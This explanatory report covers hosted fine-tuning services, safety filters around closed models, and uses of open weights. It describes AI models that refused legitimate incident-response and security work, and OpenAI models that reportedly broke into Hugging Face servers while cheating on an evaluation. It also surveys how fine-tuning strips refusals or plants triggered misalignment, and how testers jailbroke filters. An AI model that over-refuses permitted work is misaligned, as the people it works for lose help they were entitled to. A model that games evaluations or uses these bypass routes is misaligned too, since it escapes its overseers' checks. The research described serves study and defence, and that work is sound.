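Suppose the pharmacy wants every answer about a medicine to give the product's name, its price and a warning, always in that order. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for customers, most of the process works like this:

1. The pharmacy writes a file of sample conversations, each ending with the answer it wants. OpenAI requires at least 10 examples and recommends starting with 50.
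2. It uploads the file and chooses a base model and a training method.
3. OpenAI screens the examples. When it opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning in 2023, it said that it used its moderation filter and a checking system based on GPT-4.
4. OpenAI trains the model on its own servers, which takes minutes or hours.
5. It tests the new model in 13 categories of harmful content, such as hate, self-harm and advice on crime. If too many answers in any category fail, it blocks the model and tells the customer which categories were the problem.
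6. The pharmacy receives a name for the new model and puts that name in its requests. The weights stay with OpenAI.

The customer controls only a few settings. OpenAI lets customers set the number of passes through the examples, the number of examples per adjustment and a multiplier on the size of each adjustment. According to *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*, Google Cloud also lets customers choose a region and an "adapter size", which sets how many extra weights the training can use. Google's service uses low-rank fine-tuning, and in December 2025 it capped the adapter size at 16 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 8 for the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Someone with open weights can choose any rank or train every weight.

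Training on examples also leaves out the reasoning that newer models write before they answer. Google's service trains only on the final answer, and Google advised customers to turn reasoning down or off in tuned Gemini 2.5 models. A customer who wants to change how the model reasons needs a different method.

### Training with a grading rule

In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies questions and a rule for scoring answers. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes the usual cycle of reinforcement learning, with the customer's grader providing the scores. Google's version can combine up to 16 scores, each with its own weight:

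R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ

Here rₖ is the score from rule k and wₖ is the weight of that rule. The pharmacy might give a weight of 0.8 to naming the right product and 0.2 to politeness, with each score running from −1 to 1. A polite answer that names the wrong product then gets 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 1 = −0.6. A curt answer that names the right product but scores −0.5 for politeness gets 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−0.5) = 0.7.

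The scoring rule can be an exact match with a known answer, a judgement by another Gemini model, a short program or a web service that the customer runs. Google Cloud suggests a few dozen to a few hundred questions, compared with hundreds or thousands of examples for ordinary fine-tuning. This method gives the customer a lot of freedom and makes screening harder. Training could teach the model harmful behaviour even if all the uploaded questions are harmless, because the model writes its own answers during training and the scoring rule determines which ones it learns to repeat.

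According to Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models*, customers use a model that Google trains this way through an address in their own account, and it costs 1.5 times as much to use as the base model.

### Which models customers can train in late 2026

OpenAI has been closing its fine-tuning service in stages. It stopped accepting new customers on 7 May 2026, and on 2 July it shut out existing ones who hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027. On 14 January, OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, along with every fine-tuned version of them. It announced the shutdown three months ahead, although its stated minimum notice for generally available models is six months.

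OpenAI's *Deprecations* set an earlier shutdown date, 23 October 2026, for GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini. OpenAI's guide listed only o4-mini for reinforcement fine-tuning.

| Developer | Models customers can train | Methods | Who can start a job | Strongest models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | Examples and preferences | Active existing customers, until 6 January 2027 | Not on the list |
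| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Flash-Lite | Examples for all three; scoring rules for the last two; preferences for some models | Google Cloud customers | No tuning among the listed features of Gemini 4 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Haiku, offered through Amazon in 2024; current status unclear | Examples | Amazon's cloud customers | No documented service |

OpenAI's public list never included the GPT-5 or GPT-6 families. But the company ran a private trial of reinforcement fine-tuning on GPT-5 in 2025, so a model's absence from the list doesn't mean that no customer can fine-tune it. Microsoft also sold fine-tuning of GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models through its own cloud in May 2026, though it is unclear how long its service will outlast OpenAI's.

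Google is still adding to the models that customers can train. Google Cloud opened Gemini 3.5 Flash to training on examples in June 2026, about five weeks after the model's general release. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* list Gemini 3.8 Flash as following on 20 November. Both models belong to the faster, cheaper part of Google's range. The entries for the Gemini 4 models released in November describe their features in detail but don't mention tuning. They don't explicitly rule it out, and Google may add it later, as it did with 3.5 Flash. In December 2025, customers could still train Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from the upper end of the range.

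AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) called Amazon's service the only fully managed way to fine-tune a Claude model. Haiku was the smallest Claude 3 model. Anthropic's *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* named Thomson Reuters as one early customer. The publisher wanted to adapt the model to its own field. Anthropic doesn't appear to have offered customers fine-tuning of a newer model in this way.

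A fine-tuned closed model therefore lasts only as long as the developer keeps its base model running. The pharmacy could reuse its examples on another model, but it would have to train and test again. A business that fine-tuned a downloaded Qwen model in 2024 can still run the same file.

### Harmless data and weaker refusals

Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 how easily hosted fine-tuning could weaken a model's safeguards. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service and Llama 2, an open-weight model with 7 billion weights, on their own computers. They gave each model 330 harmful requests before and after training. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5, and the table gives the share that scored 5, the most harmful.

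| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions and answers) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (ordinary instructions and answers) | 4.5% → 33.9% | 0.6% → 18.8% |

Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples, still the minimum OpenAI accepts, removed most of its refusals and cost less than 20 cents. The closed model ended up more harmful than the open-weight one, so keeping its weights private did not protect it here once OpenAI had accepted the data.

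The two ordinary datasets, Alpaca and Dolly, matter more for honest customers, who are not trying to remove safeguards. They contain requests such as summarising a text or suggesting a recipe. Training on either one still raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harm rate to about a third. Qi and colleagues suggested that the model partly loses the effects of its safety training, and that training it to be helpful with everything conflicts with training it to refuse some things.

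A later study by the same lead author, from 2024, gives a more specific explanation. Safety training mostly changes the first few words of a reply. A model that starts with "I can't help with that" will usually go on to refuse, but if it starts with "Sure", its training does little to steer it back to refusing. Fine-tuning on thousands of answers that go straight to the task changes those first words and so removes the refusal. In the study, limiting how much fine-tuning could change the opening words preserved more of the safeguards. A developer can impose that limit in a hosted service, but not on downloaded copies.

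These models are old, and the figures don't apply to Gemini 3.8 Flash. But Hossain and colleagues found the same tendency when they tested open-weight models in 2026.

### Insecure code and unrelated questions

Fine-tuning can also change behavior unrelated to the training data. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues used OpenAI's service to train GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples. In each, a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw. The examples don't mention ethics, politics or harm.

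The researchers then asked the model open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world or what a bored person might try. Another model scored each answer for how well it matched human values. On eight questions the researchers had selected, the trained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as recommending dangerous activities or arguing that AI should enslave humanity. The original GPT-4o gave none on these questions. On a wider set of questions fixed in advance, the trained model's rate was about 6%, which is a better guide to how it generally behaves. The researchers named the effect emergent misalignment.

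Three comparison models help to narrow down the cause:

- A model trained on secure code for the same requests showed no such change. Training on code in general was therefore not the reason.
- In another set, the user asked for insecure code for a class on computer security, and the assistant gave the same flawed code. This model didn't become misaligned either, so the flawed code alone wasn't enough. The apparent intention behind it mattered.
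- A third model learned to comply with harmful requests. It went along with about 65% of requests on a standard test of refusals, but gave far fewer misaligned answers to the open questions. The insecure-code model accepted only about 4% of the harmful requests.

Emergent misalignment differs from the loss of refusals that Qi and colleagues measured. A developer who checks only whether a newly trained model still refuses harmful requests could find little wrong with the insecure-code model.

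Betley and colleagues also trained a version that wrote insecure code only when the request contained a marker. This version gave misaligned answers to the selected questions about half the time with the marker and less than 0.1% of the time without it. A tester who didn't know the marker could easily sample 100 answers and see no misaligned ones.

Training repeatedly on 500 examples had a much weaker effect than training on all 6,000. This may help explain why Song and colleagues, with 258 transcripts, hardly changed Gemma's habits, although the two experiments differed in many other ways.

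Researchers have since found the effect in more models and with other training data. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained open-weight models on bad medical, financial or sporting advice, and the models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. In a later version of Betley's study, published in *Nature* in 2026, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to the selected questions about 50% of the time.

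Researchers at OpenAI found a pattern in GPT-4o's internal signals that resembled a villainous character and grew stronger after training on bad answers. Further training on a few hundred good examples largely restored normal behavior. One interpretation is that the model has learned to imitate many kinds of people, and the easiest way to fit the new examples is to imitate the kind of assistant that would write them. That also fits the security-class result, since a helpful teacher would write flawed code if asked.

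The change is not always malicious. Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on outdated names for bird species from a 19th-century book, and the model then answered some unrelated questions as if it were still the 19th century. A pharmacy that fine-tunes a model on old customer letters could see a similar effect, so it would need to test the model on far more than questions about medicines.

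### How well the developers' checks work

Screening the examples stops customers who upload openly harmful material, but it is much less useful when the harm comes from the data as a whole. For example, a reviewer who reads one old bird name would not expect training on such names to change what the model says about technology.

People can also exploit this weakness deliberately. In 2024, Danny Halawi and colleagues trained GPT-4 through OpenAI's service on data in which no single example looked harmful. The resulting model acted on harmful requests 99% of the time, yet passed the researchers' safety tests. Xander Davies and colleagues argued in 2025 that any defence that judges one example or one answer at a time is vulnerable to this kind of attack. Their own attack worked on OpenAI's service and also evaded a stronger monitoring system that they had built themselves.

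Another group reported in 2025 that fine-tuning could make models from Google and Anthropic, as well as OpenAI, comply fully with dangerous requests. These results come from the researchers' own attacks on the services of the time, and the developers may have closed some of the gaps since.

A developer can also mix safety examples into the customer's data. Qi and colleagues found that this reduced the damage but did not completely undo it.

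An advantage of testing after training is that it measures the finished model, whatever the data looked like. OpenAI's 13 categories cover many harmful subjects, but none deals specifically with insecure code or deceiving the user. The guide doesn't state the pass thresholds or how many models fail, so outsiders can't judge how strict the test is. It does advise customers to run their own tests as well.

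The surest protection is to leave a model out of the service. OpenAI's timeline for closing the service doesn't give safety as the reason, so the closure isn't evidence that the checks had failed. The closure will probably do little to reduce misuse, because anyone who wants an altered model can download one far more capable than GPT-4.1. But once GPT-4o shuts down in January 2027, outside researchers will no longer be able to repeat the insecure-code experiment on the model it is best known for.

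### Versions made for particular customers

Developers of closed models make custom versions for some customers. The developer can change anything in such a version, including the training data, and the customer's influence depends on the contract.

The clearest government case is Claude Gov, which Anthropic announced in June 2025 for American national security agencies. Anthropic said that these models refuse less often when working with classified material, understand intelligence and defence documents better, and are stronger in certain languages and in reading cybersecurity data. The first of these changes affects a behaviour that ordinary hosted fine-tuning is designed to preserve. Anthropic hasn't published how much less often the models refuse, and outsiders can't test them.

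A government edition can use the same model as the public version. ChatGPT Gov, which OpenAI introduced in January 2025, let US government agencies run ChatGPT in their own section of Microsoft's cloud. The announcement described changes to hosting and security but no changes to how the model behaves.

National versions of closed models have mostly aimed to improve how the model handles a language. In 2023, OpenAI worked with Iceland's government and a local company, Miðeind, to improve GPT-4's Icelandic, with about 40 volunteers rating and correcting its answers. The following year, OpenAI announced a version of GPT-4 for Japanese, which it said was better at translating and summarising and up to three times as fast as the previous version. OpenAI did not describe a change to the model's political opinions or values in either announcement.

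Companies have commissioned deeper changes. For Harvey, a firm that sells AI tools to lawyers, OpenAI trained a model on the equivalent of 10 billion tokens of American case law. The two companies say lawyers preferred its answers to GPT-4's in 97% of comparisons, though often because they were longer and more complete. For Retro Biosciences, which studies ageing, OpenAI further trained a small version of GPT-4o on protein data. Retro then used the model to design proteins that turn ordinary cells into stem cells, which GPT-4o could not have learned to do from a file of 50 examples.

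Cybersecurity customers can now get special versions too. Google released Gemini 4 Carbon for cyber in November 2026 to defenders it has approved, though the release notes don't make clear whether it changed the model's weights or only the filters around it. OpenAI has a similar model, GPT-5.5 Cyber, in preview, but told customers on 5 November that it would shut the preview down on 1 February 2027. Customers with a special version therefore still depend on the developer to keep it running.

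## Tests of the filters around closed models

In tests, the best filters around closed models have stopped most attacks and added little to the cost of running the models. Skilled testers have still broken several versions. False alarms disproportionately affect people such as security staff, whose legitimate work resembles an attack.

### How a developer builds a filter

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how researchers at Anthropic built filters against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:

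1. They wrote a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language that names both forbidden and permitted subjects. Purifying a restricted chemical is forbidden, for example, while explaining high-school chemistry is permitted.
2. A language model without safety training wrote requests on each subject, along with answers to them.
3. Software multiplied these examples by translating them, rewording them and adding known jailbreaks. A language model also invented new attacks.
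4. The researchers trained two classifiers on the results and on a stock of harmless text. The input classifier reads the request. The output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it, and after each token it estimates the probability that the full answer will be harmful.
5. They set a threshold for each classifier. If a score goes above it, the system blocks the request or stops the answer partway through.

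The list of permitted subjects reduces false alarms because the classifiers also learn to recognize harmless chemistry. When a new danger appears, the developer can edit the rules and generate new examples instead of retraining the model.

The developer also decides whether to block a request that scores above the threshold, flag it for later review or pass it to another model. Like Fable 5, Claude Fable 5.1 passes such requests to Claude Opus 4.8 on most interfaces, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Someone with a harmless question then usually still gets an answer, and an attacker gets no more help than Opus 4.8 would give.

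### Choosing the threshold

Harmful requests are rare, so a filter with a low error rate can still block far more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter blocks 95% of harmful requests and 0.5% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, 100 are harmful, and the filter blocks 95 of them. It also blocks about 5,000 harmless requests, or about 53 for every harmful one.

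If b is the share of requests that are harmful, t the share of harmful requests that the filter catches and f the share of harmless requests that it blocks, the number of false alarms for each true one is

f(1 − b) / (tb)

A classifier with a lower threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. The table uses invented figures to show how one classifier might handle the same million requests at three thresholds.

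| Threshold | Harmful requests caught | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked | False alarms per true one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99 | 1 | 20,000 | 202 |
| Middle | 95 | 5 | 5,000 | 53 |
| High | 80 | 20 | 500 | 6 |

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. It made this margin much larger for Claude Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

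The best threshold also depends on who is asking. If a developer vets a group of users and only one in 100,000 of their requests is harmful, the middle threshold produces about 526 false alarms for each true one. The ratio would probably be worse for security professionals, because their harmless requests look more like attacks than other people's do. This is the main argument for giving vetted users a looser filter.

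### Thousands of hours of attacks

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 outsiders to attack a prototype, and about 183 took an active part. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly every forbidden question on a subject. The testers had ten such questions. An answer counted if it contained at least half as much of the relevant detail as an unguarded model's answer.

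The researchers estimate that the testers spent 4,720 hours testing, with a range of roughly 3,200 to 7,400. None of the testers' 113 reports answered all ten questions. One seemed to, but only because of a software fault that let the system send up to 128 more tokens after the filter had flagged the answer. Many of the better-scoring answers exploited the grading, for example by being so long that they mentioned many of the expected terms.

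Sharma and colleagues also measured how much each safeguard contributed, using a sample of prompts from testers who were trying hard to get round them. A model with no safeguards gave a harmful answer about 16% of the time, and ordinary safety training lowered this only to about 14%. Adding the input filter lowered it to 2%, and adding the output filter lowered it to 0.5%, so the filters accounted for most of the reduction.

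But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's website, too much for a commercial product. The researchers then built an improved version limited to chemical weapons. In automated tests, it blocked over 95% of attacks of kinds left out of its training, compared with 14% for the model alone. It refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

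The thousands of hours of human testing and the 0.38% false-alarm rate belong to different filters, although people who cite the study often put them together. When the researchers applied the improved method to the wider set of rules that the human testers had faced, false alarms came to about 1.7% of traffic. The 0.38% figure is also uncertain because it represents only about 19 of 5,000 sampled conversations.

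### A cheaper filter that reads the model's signals

A later version of this design did have universal jailbreaks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that testers found 13 serious weaknesses in it. Four of these let testers get answers to every target question in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Those four took an average of 27 hours to find.

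Methods for getting past the filter can also make the model less capable. On ordinary science questions, Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74% to 32% with one method and to 49% with another. An attacker who gets through may therefore get worse answers than an honest user. The gap between the two lower scores suggests that a better method could preserve more of the model's capability.

The researchers made three changes. The old output classifier judged an answer without seeing the question, so the new one reads both together. They then split the work into two stages, with a cheap classifier checking everything and a more expensive one checking only what the first had flagged. Finally, they replaced the first stage with a probe, which reads the model's internal signals. If h is the list of signals for a token, the probe's estimate that the conversation is harmful is

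p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + c)))

where training sets the list of numbers w and the constant c. The model has already calculated h, so the probe costs almost nothing to run. For an open-weight Google model with 27 billion weights, the researchers put the cost at about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. If that 5.5% includes nearly every harmful request, a rate of one harmful request in 10,000 overall becomes about one in 550 at the second stage, which makes the second classifier's task much easier. The final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the second classifier at 0.45.

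| Filter | Testers' attempts | Serious weaknesses | Traffic refused | Cost of the filter (older design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Question and answer read together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Two stages with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final version clearly costs less to run. Whether it is more secure is less certain, because it went through the fewest attempts, 198,000 over an estimated 1,736 hours. At the older design's rate, that many attempts would have turned up 3.7 serious weaknesses on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final version. Nobody in the paid programme found a comparable one for the two-stage version either, but outside experts later did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

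The final version's refusal rate was only slightly lower than the older design's. Cunningham and colleagues compare its 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but the older design's rate had already fallen to 0.073% by the time of their tests. All these figures come from Anthropic's tests of its own filters.

### One model with two sets of filters

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights. Anthropic sells Fable 5.1 to everyone and offers Mythos 5.1, which has looser filters, only to people and organisations it has vetted. Comparing the two therefore shows how filters change a product.

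In cybersecurity tests, filters removed almost all of Fable 5.1's advantage over Opus 4.8, the model that receives its flagged requests. With its cyber filters off, Mythos 5.1 wrote a complete working exploit (a program that takes advantage of a security flaw) in 245 of 250 trials on an old version of the Firefox browser's code. Fable 5.1 has the same ability in its weights, but its filters flagged the cyber tests so consistently that it performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8.

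The filters also affect work that isn't mainly about security. On the command-line test Terminal-Bench 4.0, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. A business that chooses a model by its best published score may therefore be relying on a result from a version it can't buy.

Outside firms tested Fable 5.1's cyber filters before its release. Anthropic reports that Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and 6,500 requests without getting a working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, its testers did get one by also using a weaker model. An automated attacker from Gray Swan drew useful answers to only two of 200 questions, and both concerned work that can serve defence as well as attack.

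These are good results for a short test. But 74 hours is too little to show that Fable 5.1's cyber filters have no flaw comparable to those found in the weapons filters. The only serious weakness in the final version of the weapons filters took 30 hours to find, and the one universal jailbreak for the version before the two-stage design took 100 hours. The sessions with a second model also show that any filter of this kind can check only what passes through its own service, and an attacker can do the rest of the work elsewhere.

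### Who decides, and what outsiders can ask for

The developer decides what its filters block, and it can change its mind quickly. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Block |
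| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many, but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, applying patches, analysing logs | Allow |

When Fable 5.1 came out in September 2026, Anthropic began letting customers use it to look for security flaws in source code, but still blocked them from doing so in compiled programs. It also made the filters more precise. According to Anthropic, users of its coding tool could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session than with Fable 5, and harmless basic questions triggered the biology filters 85% less often.

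A government can also influence the filters. On 12 June 2026, the United States put export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's filters. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time. It then trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported method in more than 99% of cases but raises more false alarms in routine coding. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic says much weaker models could find the same flaws the Amazon researchers had found with Fable 5, so the new classifier may have improved safety only slightly, despite the extra false alarms for honest programmers.

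OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also has different cyber limits for different users. At its launch in September 2026, the general version helped with defensive tasks such as reviewing code for flaws but refused to create exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. A small group of testers got the most advanced cyber features, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported before the launch. OpenAI planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue, part of its programme for security defenders, once it was confident it had set the limits correctly, according to Fortune (2026).

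Outsiders can apply to these programmes. OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the intended use, the risks and how much the applicant could contribute to cybersecurity in general. Approved users of its coding app can then turn on reduced refusals for a single request. Approved businesses may be unable to extend this access to their own customers or products, as OpenAI prohibited this under an earlier form of the access for GPT-5.5.

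Anthropic runs one programme for cybersecurity and another for the life sciences. In September 2026, the cybersecurity programme offered looser filters only on weaker Claude models, with Mythos-class models to follow. The life sciences programme had enrolled its first users of Mythos 5.1 in partnership with the US government. Only organisations in the United States could use Mythos 5.1 then, so a hospital laboratory in Brazil with a good reason to use it would have had to wait.

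### Hugging Face's investigation

In July 2026, attackers broke into the servers of the download site Hugging Face. OpenAI later confirmed that the attackers were its models, which had been trying to cheat on an evaluation. Hugging Face's security team had a log of more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions and wanted to use AI models to work out what had happened.

The team first sent the log to closed models through their APIs. The analysis involved real attack commands and malicious code, and the developers' safeguards blocked the requests. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), these safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Fortune (2026), citing a later account by the company, reported that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable and that they refused much of the work.

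Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, on its own servers. With the model's help, the team took hours instead of days to reconstruct the attack, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. Neither the attackers' data nor the credentials had to leave the company. GLM-5.2 was some months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity, but it was more useful for this job than a stronger model that refused to do it.

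Anthropic hadn't meant to block such work. In its list from early July, it classed log analysis and incident response as benign and said that any blocks there were likely to be false alarms. The new classifier from the export-control dispute had a higher rate of false alarms and had been in public use for about two weeks. It may have contributed to the refusals, but Hugging Face didn't publish the requests, and some refusals may have come from the models' own training.

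A better classifier would solve only part of this problem. The same commands can appear in an attacker's session and in an investigator's log, and the text doesn't always show which is which. The developer would also have to know who is asking, which requires vetting users before the emergency. Hugging Face advised other defenders to have a capable model tested and ready to run on their own servers. It added that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

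This account comes from one company and doesn't include the number of failed requests. But Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many other defenders were seeing high refusal rates across the leading models.

### Filters that a business can add

The pharmacy from earlier sections can put its own filters on a closed model's inputs and outputs. It might block questions about prescription drugs or hold back any answer that states a dose. It can use an existing classifier instead of training one from scratch. Meta released the weights of Llama Guard in 2023, and in 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, which takes the operator's written rules as input each time it runs, so the pharmacy can change those rules without any training.

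A request then has to pass both the developer's filters and the pharmacy's. If they block 0.5% and 1% of harmless requests and their mistakes are independent, together they block

1 − (1 − 0.005)(1 − 0.01) ≈ 1.5%

If a developer's filter misses 5% of harmful requests and a pharmacy's filter misses 20%, the two together would miss 0.05 × 0.20 = 1%, provided their errors were independent. The real share is probably higher, because classifiers that read the same text tend to make the same mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues compared scores on attempted jailbreaks and found that two separate classifiers agreed with each other more than either did with a probe, which reads the model's internal activations. Pairing a classifier with the probe improved security the most. The pharmacy could attach a probe only to an open-weight model that it runs itself.

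Because these filters only remove answers, they can't make the remaining ones more careful, which takes a better prompt or fine-tuning.

A pharmacy that uses a closed model can't lift the developer's restrictions by adding its own software. If the model refuses a harmless question about the lethal dose of a painkiller, the pharmacy can apply for looser limits where the developer offers them. Its software can also automatically send refused questions to an open-weight model on its own servers, where it controls the filters. This gets the customer an answer without changing the closed model's limits, but the pharmacy has to pay for the extra hardware and take responsibility for what the open-weight model writes.

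## Open-weight models after release: what the records show

Most published research that needs a model's weights uses them to train the model on new data. People have also uploaded thousands of model copies with the refusals removed. These copies are easy to find, and they answer dangerous questions, but there is little evidence of who uses them or what for.

### What researchers do with open weights

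*The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025), a survey for the policy centre CSET, covers about 550 papers from 2019 to 2024 that mentioned one of eight families of open-weight models. In 258 of them, the researchers did something that required the weights. The shares in the table add up to more than 100% because many papers fall into more than one category.

| Use | Share of the 258 papers | Possible with a closed model? |
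|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 67% | In a limited form |
| Examining the model's internals | 27% | In a very limited form |
| Compressing the model | 27% | No |
| Other modifications | 16% | No |
| Continued training on large amounts of general text | 8% | No |
| Combining models or parts of models | 8% | No |
| Testing how a model runs on particular hardware | 1% | No |

Of the 174 papers that fine-tuned a model, 149 trained it on new data. To judge whether a hosted service would have been enough, Miller and colleagues compared the fine-tuning papers with what OpenAI's service allowed. It accepted at most 512 megabytes of examples, offered a handful of settings and reported three statistics about the training. Most of the papers used more data than that, a method OpenAI didn't offer, or settings that customers couldn't change.

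By contrast, the survey found 129 papers that used the closed models GPT-4 or Claude 3, and all of them prompted the model rather than fine-tuning it. When the researchers searched specifically for papers that fine-tuned a closed model, they found eight, all of which used OpenAI's older GPT-3 or GPT-3.5.

Prompting still allows a lot of research, such as testing a model's knowledge or having it label data, but researchers depend on what the developer discloses. One team tested GPT-4 on mathematics before the model had an API, so they had to use the ChatGPT website, where they couldn't set the temperature or find out exactly which version they were testing.

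The 67% figure is a share of the research that needed weights, because Miller and colleagues left out papers that only prompted an open-weight model. The share of all research with open-weight models must be lower. Miller and colleagues also chose the most-cited papers and couldn't see unpublished work by businesses, so the survey is better evidence of what weights make possible than of how often people use them.

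Some of this work made models safer by strengthening their refusals, which takes the same access as removing them. Researchers in Singapore found and edited several layers in Llama 2 and Mistral models that mattered for safety. The edited models resisted jailbreaks better, and their answers to ordinary requests did not get worse.

### Adapting models to chemistry and medicine

Researchers at Ohio State University built a set of chemistry problems and fine-tuned several open-weight models on it. One of the resulting models beat the much larger GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on many chemistry tasks.

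In 2023, Zeming Chen and colleagues continued training Llama 2 on about 48 billion tokens of medical articles, abstracts and guidelines to make a model called Meditron. On medical tests, it scored about 3 percentage points higher than the strongest model they had fine-tuned from Llama 2 without this extra training. The largest version of Meditron came within 5% of GPT-4.

The gain was small for so much text, probably because Llama 2's original training data already included a good deal of medical writing. A customer of a closed model could not have done this training. The 48 billion tokens, at about four bytes each, would fill roughly 375 files of the largest size OpenAI accepted.

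### Retraining DeepSeek-R1 to answer political questions

The best-known attempt to change what an open-weight model says about politics is R1-1776. DeepSeek-R1, which came out in January 2025, often refused to discuss subjects that the Chinese government censors, such as the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989, or answered with the government's position. A month later, the American search company Perplexity released a version that it had retrained to answer such questions. According to its announcement, *Open-sourcing R1 1776* (2025), the work went as follows:

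1. Experts drew up a list of about 300 subjects that the Chinese government censors.
2. Perplexity built a classifier to recognise these subjects in several languages. It ran the classifier on questions from customers who had agreed to let the company train on them, removed any with personal information, and kept about 40,000.
3. It collected factual answers to these questions, complete with written-out reasoning. The company described this as one of the hardest parts.
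4. It trained DeepSeek-R1 on the questions and answers.

Perplexity then tested both models on more than 1,000 questions in several languages. Human annotators and language models judged whether each answer dodged the question or gave a sanitised version. Perplexity reported that the original model often evaded or sanitised its answers and that the retrained one answered freely. For instance, when asked how Taiwanese independence might affect Nvidia's share price, DeepSeek-R1 recited China's official position on Taiwan, while R1-1776 discussed supply chains and investors. The two models scored about the same on tests of mathematics and reasoning.

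This changed the model's behavior more than its abilities, since DeepSeek-R1's original training data evidently covered these events. But Perplexity chose the subjects, the training answers and the test questions, so the test could easily have missed a subject that nobody at the company thought of.

In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025), Can Rager and colleagues tested a smaller version of R1-1776, with 70 billion weights, for remaining censorship. Their program writes the start of the model's reply so that the model continues with subjects it won't discuss, then asks about those subjects to check whether it refuses. The model showed no sign of the old censorship at full precision, but some of the refusals and official answers came back in a compressed copy.

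Rounding may explain this, because compression stores each weight less precisely and fine-tuning often changes a weight only slightly. If fine-tuning moves a weight from 0.50 to 0.52 and compression then rounds it to the nearest tenth, the stored value is 0.5, the same as without fine-tuning. Whatever the cause, the censorship was still partly there, and people who run large models on their own computers usually run compressed copies. The result doesn't show how the full-sized R1-1776 behaves when compressed.

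### How many copies have lost their safeguards

Published counts of open-weight models without safeguards differ by a factor of four. Casper said in a late 2025 talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, that searching Hugging Face for "uncensored" or "abliterated" turned up about 7,000 models. According to Tech Against Terrorism figures reported by CBS News, Hugging Face hosted more than 29,000 repositories at the end of September 2026 that advertised models as uncensored or without safeguards.

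Part of the difference is growth over those roughly ten months. Part may come from the wording, because "without safeguards" can cover labels that Casper's two search terms would miss. The two figures don't show how large each part is.

Both figures are counts of repositories, not of different models. A repository is a page with its own set of files, and one model can have many. For example, one person might remove a model's refusals and upload the result, and three others might each upload three compressed copies of it, each on its own page. A search would then find ten repositories, all from a single edit.

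The label is also only the uploader's claim. Some of these edits may have failed, and some may have damaged the model so badly that nobody would want it. But the counts exclude private copies, models on other websites, and unlabeled models that lost some of their refusals through ordinary fine-tuning.

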